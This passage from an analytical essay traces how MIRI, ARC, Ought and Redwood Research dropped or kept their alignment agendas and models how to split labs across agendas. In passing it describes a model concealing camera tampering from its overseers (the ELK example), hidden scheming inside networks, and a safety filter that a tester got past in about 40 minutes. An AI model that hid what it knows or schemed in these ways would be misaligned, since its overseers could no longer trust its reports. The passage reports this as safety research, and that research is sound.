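| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The first area concerns how to reason about unproved facts, or about a world that includes the reasoner. MIRI's best-known result in this area, logical induction, is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Vingean reflection covers problems like the Löbian obstacle. Error tolerance means designing systems that stay safe when their designers make mistakes, and value specification means telling a system what to aim for.

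Soares's own scores for the programme were highest for the work closest to pure logic and lowest for the work closest to making an actual AI system safe. The low predictions for 2017 partly reflect a plan to spend fewer hours on public work.

In July 2016, about three years after turning to mathematics, MIRI announced that it would spend half of its research time on a second agenda, about the kind of machine learning then in use (MIRI's *New paper* (2016)). Staff classified most of that work under error tolerance and value specification, the two areas with the least progress. By December 2017 they were listing most of the second agenda as part of agent foundations.

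In April 2017 senior staff also decided that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, might arrive sooner than they had thought. They pointed to the money and talent entering the field and to AlphaGo, which had beaten the best human Go players without any big new idea. They also now thought AGI was more likely to share features with current machine learning, which weakened the premise that nobody knew what such systems would look like. This made research on actual machine learning systems relatively more attractive, though it didn't refute the programme, whose theory was supposed to hold for any design.

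### The 2017 programme

Instead of concentrating on those systems, MIRI put most of its new effort into finding an alternative to them. MIRI (2017) set out the reasoning by working backwards from a good outcome:

1. AGI will arrive before any other technology that could end the period of greatest danger.
2. People could safely use an early AGI, kept as limited as possible, for the few scientific and engineering tasks needed to end that period.
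3. The project that builds it must take security seriously and be far enough ahead of its rivals to spend time on safety.
4. Its developers must understand how each part of the system solves its share of a problem.
5. Leading developers must therefore choose understandable designs early, because most designs can't be made safe afterwards without years of delay.

MIRI aimed its research at the last step in this chain. Even if each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, all five would hold only about 17 per cent of the time. MIRI claimed that the chain was the most plausible route to a good outcome, not that it was likely to hold.

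The research was an attempt to replace gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, which adjusts a network's internal numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. The resulting network is hard to understand. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) wrote that the new programme sought "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" that would be transparent from the start. His main argument was an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people have other goals and use birth control. An AI shaped by a similar process might also end up with goals its developers never chose.

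This plan fits awkwardly with the April 2017 judgement that AGI might resemble present-day machine learning. If AGI did resemble it and such systems could not be made safe, an alternative was urgently needed. But the alternative would help only if the leading laboratories gave up methods that were working for them. By then, MIRI doubted those methods strongly enough for its doubt to determine which evidence-based plan it chose.

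The new programme also had much in common with the old one. Soares described it as attacking the same sort of problem from new angles, and told readers who weren't excited by logical induction that they probably wouldn't like the new work either. While working on it, he found a solution to the original version of the problem of approving a successor. MIRI hired software engineers, but they wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language close to mathematical logic. MIRI had required an extremely close match in "research taste" from earlier recruits, and it relaxed this only somewhat. In the Stanford project's terms, it was hiring for fit, which tends to preserve an organization's way of thinking even when its plans change.

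### "Largely failed"

In November 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointment with the concrete results. In December 2020 it published *2020 Updates and Strategy*, by Malo Bourgon, then chief operating officer. It included a long statement from Soares, who wrote that the project had "largely failed" because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

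Soares could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, but he said that work had gone too slowly given how soon AGI might come. Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them, some tried to rescue the programme, and others began new experiments. Bourgon listed possible next steps, from housing many different approaches to committing to an entirely new one. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) told supporters more briefly that the programme had made less concrete progress than expected and would be scaled back.

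MIRI ended the programme less than four years after starting it and a year after first admitting disappointment. By then its spending had risen from about $1.9 million in 2017 to more than $7.4 million in 2020, and recruiting had been difficult. MIRI had planned to add ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, but by late 2018 it had a net gain of two. Soares gave up a programme built partly on his own ideas, whereas Shockley stuck with his diode for years without appreciable sales.

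The delay might have been shorter if the programme had been easier to judge. Its aim was "deconfusion", or thinking about a topic without talking nonsense, and Soares admitted in 2018 that people would have to recognize such progress mostly through abstract arguments. MIRI had also decided to keep most new results private, partly because they might help others build dangerous AI, though it expected to lose useful criticism from outsiders. Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell which of Soares's three explanations was right. Of the three, only a flaw in the theory would count against the programme's premises.

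The programme's failure did not change the belief behind it. Bourgon wrote that the failure had made MIRI's research leaders no less pessimistic about other people's proposals, and that the institute's next directions were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere. This is not illogical, since the failure of one alternative to gradient descent doesn't make gradient descent safer.

### Policy first

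MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In 2023 it chose policy and communications, and it announced the change in January 2024, a few months after Bourgon had become chief executive. Its main objective was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which it had been founded to speed up. Bourgon explained that MIRI had long put more hope in a technical solution because such an agreement looked hard to get. But MIRI had become less hopeful that a technical solution would be found in time, and politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected.

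Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, criticized the change in a footnote to the announcement. She wrote that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and she wanted more technical work that could persuade regulators and laboratories, with less reliance on philosophical arguments aimed at the public. Supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly welcomed the change, but one reader of MIRI's update there asked whether people recruited for their technical knowledge could do outreach. Beckman and Burton found the same problem in start-ups, whose early teams limited what they could add later.

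MIRI kept its agent foundations team at the same size after 2020, then parted ways with the researchers, including Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, in mid-2024. Its leaders had considered redirecting the team or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, but they no longer had enough hope in the work to keep supporting it. They never published a verdict on agent foundations like the one on the 2017 programme. The team left eleven years after MIRI turned to mathematics and seven years after MIRI itself judged that AGI might look like existing machine learning.

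Supporters disagreed about the split. One had drafted an open letter against it, but after talking to the team he decided that the research would be healthier in a separate organization, with its own budget and agendas, than in one that didn't believe in it. Another asked why a group that wanted to buy time would not support research that could use that time. The separate organization was slow to appear. A network set up to support several of the researchers received only small grants, so they mostly sought funding individually. As at Shockley's laboratory, the people who believed in the rejected strategy left to pursue it elsewhere, but they found no backer comparable to Sherman Fairchild.

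In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience that argues for a halt. During that year's fundraiser, an employee looking back at the older programmes called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and praised the book (MIRI (2025)). The employee dated a failed research push to 2020 and 2021 and called it "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. MIRI entered 2026 still placing policy and communications ahead of research.

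### Did anything last?

MIRI can be read as evidence against the imprinting thesis. It reversed its original aim within about three years, later dropped its conferences, and twice replaced or cut back its main research programme. Its founder led some of these changes and didn't prevent the others, which fits Kim and Kim's finding that start-ups change more readily while they still have their founders. Bourgon also wrote that MIRI did not want to build much into its identity, and that it should simply drop an old belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong.

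Agent foundations is a partial exception, since the work continued for years after MIRI had turned its main effort elsewhere. But it used a small part of the budget and still produced results, so its continuation is only weak evidence of inertia.

On the other reading, the institute changed only its means and kept its mission, its belief that alignment is very hard, and its doubt about mainstream methods.

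The mission, the first of Hannan and Freeman's core features, is the weakest evidence of continuity. MIRI insisted in 2013 that its mission had not changed, and Bourgon described the same goal in 2024. But a mission to make smarter-than-human AI turn out well is broad enough to cover both building it quickly and banning it. The tax forms stated a more specific purpose, and its wording changed in 2007.

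The two beliefs are more specific and recur in every later change of plan. In 2015 MIRI called it dangerous to create a powerful AI without understanding why it works. In 2018 Soares expected systems like today's to be too opaque to align, even if researchers made them much more robust. In 2024 Bourgon wrote that the field mostly worked on questions that did not address the main difficulty. MIRI came closest to adopting mainstream methods in its second agenda of 2016, which was no longer a separate agenda within a year and a half.

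If these beliefs are an imprint, they date from about 2002 and 2003, since in 2000 Yudkowsky had believed nearly the opposite. As at Zeiss, the formative period would then have come some years after the founding. The independent evidence for such a period is Yudkowsky's account of his change of mind, which he wrote about six years later to teach readers how to admit mistakes. The organization was so small in 2003 that its beliefs were hard to distinguish from his. An organizational imprint is plausible because people who joined much later, such as Soares, hold the same views. But selection could also explain this, since people who already agreed with Yudkowsky were the most likely to apply, and MIRI chose among them partly by taste.

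### Imprint or considered belief

MIRI's leaders would give a simpler explanation, that they still believe alignment is hard because it is hard. They can point out that nobody, including them, has solved it in two decades. One reader of the 2024 update thought this was weak evidence, because he estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches, many of them from similar backgrounds. He worried that MIRI was "over-anchoring" on its own concepts, and he compared the field to late nineteenth-century physics, when the search for the ether went on for decades because everyone shared the same wrong assumption.

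New evidence could distinguish between the two explanations if MIRI said beforehand what would change its mind. Soares published scores for his research predictions, but MIRI has no comparable list of results that would make it think alignment is easier than it had believed. Without one, it can dismiss any success with existing systems as irrelevant to the real difficulty, and nobody can tell whether the dismissal is fair. Another reader foresaw this problem, writing that if there was apparent progress over the next few years, most people wouldn't be able to tell whether it was real, and MIRI could lose its credibility either way.

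It is also a warning sign when a conclusion stays the same while the arguments for it keep changing, as in Yudkowsky's description of himself in 2001. MIRI's main argument about opaque systems seems to have stayed much the same from 2015 to 2024, which suggests a considered belief. But when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 appeared, some staff became more pessimistic about how much time was left, while other people saw the same models follow ordinary instructions and became more hopeful. It is harder to establish whether MIRI's staff also reconsidered the difficulty of alignment at that point.

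An annual survey asking current and former MIRI staff how difficult they think alignment is would show whether people's views diverge once they leave. The agent foundations researchers would be especially useful to ask because they no longer depend on MIRI for a salary. When most of MIRI's researchers estimated in autumn 2023 how long AGI would take to arrive, the median was 9 years and the mean 14.6, with one researcher at 52, so they did not simply repeat a shared figure. The survey should also include alignment researchers of similar training who never worked at MIRI. If they examined the same evidence and mostly reached MIRI's conclusion, how long MIRI has held that conclusion would explain little about why its researchers believe it.

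## Alignment organizations built around one research agenda

MIRI's changes of strategy are hard to judge partly because its aims were broad. Three younger nonprofits, the Alignment Research Center, Ought and Redwood Research, each began with a narrower idea about how to align AI, so it is easier to tell what they kept of it. Most of the evidence again comes from what their own staff wrote.

### The Alignment Research Center

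Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, when he left and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). His main premise, set out in a 2016 essay, was that developers might build very powerful AI by scaling up existing machine learning methods, so researchers could start work on aligning such systems without waiting for a theory of intelligence. He called this "prosaic" alignment.

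ARC's first agenda was eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting an AI system to report what it knows. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict normal-looking footage even though its internal picture of the world includes the tampering. ARC wanted a training method that would make the model report the tampering. Rewarding correct answers isn't enough, because wherever people can check the answers, a model that reports what it knows gives the same ones as a model that reports what a person watching the footage would believe.

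Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) assumed that a better method for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) existed, and that they could find it by reasoning about worst cases before dangerous systems arrived. They would propose a method and then look for a plausible way for it to fail, but no method survived this test. A visitor thought ELK made sense as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. Within about a year, ARC had moved to the more basic question of what it would mean to explain a neural network's behaviour.

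The Alignment Research Center (ARC) developed the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection from its work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). If developers could explain why a model usually predicts normal camera footage, they might notice when it did so for a different reason, such as a tampered camera. ARC quickly gave up its first method but continued to work on the same problem and to focus on theory.

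Meanwhile a second team at ARC was testing whether existing models could do dangerous things. That work needed engineers and access to the newest models, while the theory team needed mathematicians. At the end of 2023 the testers became an independent nonprofit, now called METR, leaving ARC with the theory work. METR described the move as the end of its incubation at ARC. Like the engineers who left Shockley, the testers took a different line of work to a new organization instead of changing the old one, though apparently without a quarrel.

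Christiano left in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, where, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano*, he was to design and run tests of the most advanced models. Jacob Hilton, who had also worked at OpenAI, took over. ARC kept its agenda, and one researcher wrote on its website that conceptual progress in 2025 was the fastest since he first interned there in 2022. This suggests the agenda was more than Christiano's personal project, though he may still have influenced it, since ARC posts from around this time list him as a collaborator.

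Most of that progress came from a conjecture called the matching sampling principle, which ARC researcher Mike Winer explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). According to the conjecture, for any type of neural network and any degree of precision, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the network's behaviour at least as well as testing it on random inputs, on average over random networks of that type. A mechanistic method works from the network's internal numbers, without assuming that untested cases resemble tested ones.

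One of Winer's examples concerns prime factors. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. She checks 1,000 of them and finds that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52 per cent. The mechanistic method begins with a reason to expect 50 per cent and lets each result count only for itself, so the surplus of 20 among the thousand barely matters:

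0.5 + 20 / 2^30 ≈ 50.000002 per cent

This is much closer to the truth, since mathematicians have proved that the share approaches one half as the range grows.

The difference matters for safety because a model's worst behaviour may be very rare. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in ten million, a set of one million random tests has about a 90% chance of missing it. ARC hopes instead to use the model's internal workings to estimate the risk, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

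By 2026 ARC had a method that beat sampling for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, when the weights were random. But training gives a network the structure that makes it useful or dangerous. ARC plans to record this structure as it appears during training and feed it to the estimator. Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He also couldn't begin to say how anomaly detection, the part of the agenda closest to ELK, would work, and ARC has mostly put it aside.

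Christiano came back as executive director in the summer of 2026, and Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes two bets. He thinks the first, that all computational phenomena have good explanations, is very likely to be true. He puts the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

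ARC's oldest premise has not weakened. Christiano can fairly say that his 2016 essay describes the AI of 2026 well, and *What just happened?*, an essay otherwise severe about his influence, agrees that his prediction came true. The premise that theory can lead to a working method in time is doubtful. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critic pointed out that a search for explanations has limited resources. It would have to devote some of them to explaining a model's hidden scheming, which doesn't help the model perform its task, but none to countless other features that don't help either. The critic could not see how to arrange this. Someone who had returned to ARC, presumably Christiano, replied in 2026 that the answers were now much clearer and bolder, though not necessarily more comforting.

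### Ought and Redwood Research

Ought, a nonprofit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, began with factored cognition. Ought described it as breaking the thinking behind a difficult answer into small pieces that individuals could supervise without knowing the big picture. To judge whether a long report supports its conclusion, for example, one person might check a table, another might check whether a paragraph follows from it, and a third might combine their answers without reading the report.

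Ought tested whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into smaller steps. If this worked, people could supervise a machine more capable than themselves by checking each step, even when nobody could check the whole. Christiano publicly supported Ought, and his own proposal at the time, iterated amplification, relied on a similar idea. Ought's agenda assumed that people can split hard questions this way without losing what makes them hard, and that experiments on human volunteers would reveal something about future machines.

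Ought built software for these experiments and ran them with human participants. By 2019 it was studying factored evaluation, in which participants judge pieces of an argument instead of producing an answer. Evidence came slowly, and Ought's staff later recalled that choosing the right task had been one of the difficulties. This is a serious problem for this kind of research because when a group fails, the cause may be the task, the way somebody split it, or the idea of splitting tasks at all. Critics of iterated amplification had a more basic doubt. They suspected that the difficult part of a problem lies in how its pieces interact.

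Ought finished the experiments at the end of 2019. *Automating reasoning about the future at Ought* describes its next project, Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. As language models improved, Elicit became a research assistant that searches and summarizes scientific papers. Ought's staff saw this as the same agenda in a new form, because Elicit was meant to work through steps that a person could check. They also said that they liked building things and that users quickly told them what worked. One said they probably wouldn't have had a product if they had been working on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

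In September 2023 Ought sold its intellectual property to Elicit, which became a separate company, and transferred most of its staff there. Ought (2023) explained that an independent board, with Christiano as one of its three members, had approved the sale so that Elicit could raise money and grow. Elicit raised $9 million in venture funding. Ought's staff do not seem to have continued the experiments for long after they became unrewarding. It is less clear whether the results had changed anyone's mind about factored cognition or whether language models had offered a better use of the staff's time.

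Redwood Research began its first large project in 2021, hoping that adversarial training could make an AI system almost perfectly reliable. In adversarial training, people search for inputs that make a system fail, and developers train it on those failures. Redwood tried this on a filter meant to block any story continuation in which someone gets hurt. Daniel Ziegler acknowledged in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that the filter fell well short. It still failed on randomly chosen examples, adversarial training had not lowered that failure rate, and a colleague took only about 40 minutes to write a very gory passage that it let through. The task was also a poor test of alignment because the filter could fail just by misunderstanding a sentence, so a larger model would have improved the results without teaching Redwood much. Ziegler thought better training choices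 might have helped, so he didn't regard the project as a proper negative result, and the team planned to continue with simpler tasks. By the following spring, outsiders understood that Redwood had largely abandoned the programme.

### Four reasons to expect delay

The organizations therefore gave up or transformed their first programmes within about two years. That is quicker than one might expect from the following argument, which is probably the best general case for thinking that organizations of this kind hold on too long:

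1. They hire people who believe in the agenda and have the skills it needs.
2. Donors give them money to pursue it.
3. Evidence against its premises comes slowly and is ambiguous.
4. Changing the agenda costs them staff and reputation.

If all four hold, nobody inside has much reason to raise doubts, and the evidence is rarely clear enough to force the question.

ARC has advertised for researchers "with a theoretical background", who would be of limited use if it turned to, say, testing commercial products. AI safety groups also tend to recruit from a small circle. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing members for a new team, says that applicants he already knows are much easier to assess than strangers. But skill and belief need not go together. Ought's staff included people who could build software,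 so they already had skills they needed to turn to Elicit. ARC's theorists would find it harder to leave theory, yet one of them has published a frank list of the gaps in the agenda. In these cases, staff members' skills seem to limit an organization more than their beliefs do.

Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support* (2020) cites research on factored cognition, Ought's original agenda, as the reason for a grant of $1,593,333. But Ought could spend the money as it liked, and that year it was already building a forecasting tool. Elicit's investors probably constrain it more than the grant constrained Ought, since they bought a share in a product. Redwood also changed direction while relying mainly on Open Philanthropy. The small number of donors may do more to hold organizations to an agenda than the terms of any grant. An organization that knows its main donor likes a particular idea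 has a reason not to voice doubts about it, even when the grant lets it do something else.

The part of the argument about evidence holds up best. ELK produced no experiment that could have refuted it, Ought's results depended on which tasks it chose, and Redwood could blame its execution. *What just happened?* adds that almost any line of alignment research is easy to justify, because the future could go in so many ways and a researcher can focus on the ones in which the work matters.

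ARC's present agenda is better in this respect, because researchers can check whether its methods beat sampling. ARC has even opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. But good results there would mostly support the part of the agenda that already works. The riskier part concerns trained networks, and ARC could improve its scores on random ones for years without learning whether the rest of the agenda is possible.

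Christiano wrote that if ARC fails, there is a significant probability that it will find out within six to twelve months. To see what this is worth, suppose that probability is one half, and start from his 10 per cent chance of success. After a year in which nothing has clearly gone wrong, the chance of success would be

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

If a failing agenda had only a 5 per cent chance of producing bad news in a given year, a year without any would raise the estimated chance that the agenda works only from 10 to about 10.5 per cent. Such a year should therefore reassure donors much less about an agenda like ELK than about one whose failure would be easier to see.

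Start-ups that changed their founder's employment model lost more staff, and a research group that drops its agenda might too. By early 2023 about ten people had left Redwood, some in layoffs, though it had also hired very fast, and some would probably have left anyway. Its reputation doesn't seem to have suffered from admitting failure. One reader of Ziegler's post praised it for not trying to put the research in a good light, and said it made him hopeful about the field. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, two of Redwood's leaders, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, recall giving up another programme, on understanding the insides of neural networks, in about December 2022, roughly a year after starting it. They say they like to keep track of whether work still serves its original goal or has acquired a new justification.

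ARC and Ought avoided much of the difficulty of changing strategy by splitting. At ARC, the newer work moved to a separate organization and the original kind of research stayed. At Ought, most of the staff moved with the newer work to a new company, in which the nonprofit kept a stake.

The four-part argument explains why a doubtful agenda can be hard to judge, but it predicts more delay than these organizations show. ARC comes closest to fitting the argument. It has replaced its methods several times in five years but has kept looking for a theoretical solution that would hold up in the worst case. That could be an imprint of its founder, who recruited staff for that work, or a sensible choice by people who are good at theory. Three organizations are too few to settle the matter, and a small group that kept its first agenda until it ran out of money might leave few records.

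### Programmes that do not combine

MIRI's Nate Soares suspects that the whole field has a related problem. In a 2023 post he argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that quadrupling a team of highly skilled researchers would not finish the job in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each new researcher with a strong vision sets off in a new direction. He saw no synergy between Yudkowsky's programme and Christiano's, and thought that adding John Wentworth, another independent thinker, did not really speed up either. He thought assistants might make a leading researcher twice as fast, but he had tried several times to get more than one such leader working on the same programme, and failed.

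He reasons that there are very many possible approaches, and that people need an intuition to guide them through these. Few people have one, and those who do rarely share it. In his crudest model, every visionary would succeed after 30 years of work, so adding more visionaries would not produce a solution any sooner.

Soares conceded that real paths differ in length, and this matters more than his model suggests. Suppose each path is equally likely to take any length of time between 10 and 50 years, and the researchers work on separate paths. The expected wait for the first success is then 10 + 40 / (*n* + 1) years, where *n* is the number of paths. The average wait is 30 years with one researcher, 18 with four and 14 with nine. The field finishes much sooner even though the researchers never combine their work. Each extra path helps less than the last, which fits Soares's complaint that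 progress doesn't rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

Before he took over ARC, Jacob Hilton replied that several groups were already working on interpretability, which tries to read the computations inside neural networks, and on scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Both areas had grown a lot in a couple of years, though he knew that Soares valued them less than he did. He also suggested that a direction may not be very productive if someone has worked on it for many years without winning anyone over. He thought researchers could form their own view of which agendas were plausible, then defer more to others when choosing among them. He expected the choice to become clearer as AI advanced and theoretical ideas became testable.

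Hilton's later career is weak evidence for his side, since he went on to lead a programme that somebody else had started. Soares could answer that he had allowed for exceptions in which a leading researcher finds one or two people who see things the same way. ARC's recent work is a better test. Winer calls the search for estimators "extremely parallelizable", because different academics can take different types of network, but the work on real-world data still requires too much background to hand out. Researchers' efforts on an agenda may therefore start to stack only once somebody has divided it into separate problems. Until then, the agenda would look just as Soares describes.

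Hilton's point about unpopular directions implies that if an organization's agenda attracts nobody new, its staff should take that as some evidence against the agenda. But popularity is a poor guide to where one more researcher would do the most good, because a popular agenda already has plenty of people.

### When loyalty to an unlikely agenda helps

Philosophers of science worked on this problem long before alignment organizations existed. Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a scientific community may do best when some of its members pursue the less promising theory. If every scientist pursued the theory that was most likely given the evidence, nobody would work on the alternative. He suggested that less noble motives can help, since a scientist who wants personal credit may choose the less crowded field.

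A small example illustrates the benefit. Suppose that at most one of two alignment agendas can succeed. Agenda A is workable with probability 0.6, agenda B with probability 0.2, and neither is workable with probability 0.2. If an agenda is workable, each laboratory on it has a 30 per cent chance of solving it, independently of the others, so *n* laboratories solve it with probability 1 − 0.7^*n*. With ten laboratories, *a* of them on A and *b* on B, the chance that somebody succeeds is

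0.6 × (1 − 0.7^*a*) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.7^*b*)

| Laboratories on A | Laboratories on B | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.19 |

The best division puts three laboratories on agenda B, even though it probably won't work. Everyone in those laboratories could agree that agenda A is three times as likely to be workable and still be right to stay on B. The first laboratory on B adds six percentage points to the chance of success, while the tenth on A adds less than one, because the other nine would very probably have solved it anyway.

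In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Kevin Zollman asked how a variety of approaches survives when scientists learn from one another. His main example is the cause of stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, researchers mostly dropped the idea that bacteria were responsible. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, were proved right and later won a Nobel Prize. In Zollman's model, scientists who see all of each other's results can be misled by a few unlucky ones and collectively abandon the better theory. Very strong initial beliefs protect against this because a run of bad results doesn't change them quickly. By this reasoning, a founder's stubbornness may benefit the field even when it harms the founder's own organization.

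Christiano defends ARC on similar grounds. He estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup plan if they do. He would not want everyone to work on it. When a reader questioned his figures, he said that one of the main arguments against a project like ARC is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle, but AI systems could still take over because developers apply them badly. In that case ARC's researchers would do more good by helping to apply the methods.

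The defence fails in several circumstances, and the same example can be used to find them.

The case for dividing laboratories between agendas A and B fails when there are four or fewer. All of them should then work on A, because the fourth laboratory on A adds slightly more than the first would add on B. Alignment was once small enough that this might have applied, depending on how likely the main agenda seemed to succeed.

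Too many loyal laboratories are also a problem, because seven laboratories on B and three on A do slightly worse than ten on A. Transformer reports that AI safety research tends to gather in a few small clusters. Kitcher's argument doesn't support an agenda that is popular but unlikely to succeed.

The two agendas must also fail for different reasons. The example assumes that B works only when A does not, which makes B as useful as possible. If B could work only in cases where A also worked, three laboratories on B would provide very little protection against A failing. Christiano criticizes mainstream alignment methods on these grounds because he expects many of them to fail together. He has to show that ARC's approach would still work when they failed. His reason is that it depends on explaining what a network computes, while they depend mostly on observing or shaping its behavior.

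Finally, the defence fails when loyalty doesn't respond to evidence. Suppose new results cut B's chance of being workable from 0.2 to 0.02 and leave A's at 0.6. The seven-to-three division now succeeds 56 per cent of the time, and moving everyone to A would raise that to 58 per cent. The loss is only two points, but the three laboratories on B now contribute about one point between them, and they might have looked for a third agenda instead. Staff who stay because they can't imagine being wrong won't notice when this happens. Zollman found the same danger in his model, where very strong beliefs preserve useful variety, but the variety lasts too long when scientists also see little of each other's work.

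Organizations have to publish honest odds for their agendas, since donors and recruits can't divide the work sensibly if every laboratory claims to be the most likely to succeed. Christiano has published his odds for ARC and estimated that failure might become apparent by roughly the first half or the summer of 2027. But his post, like MIRI's statements, lists no results that would count as failure.
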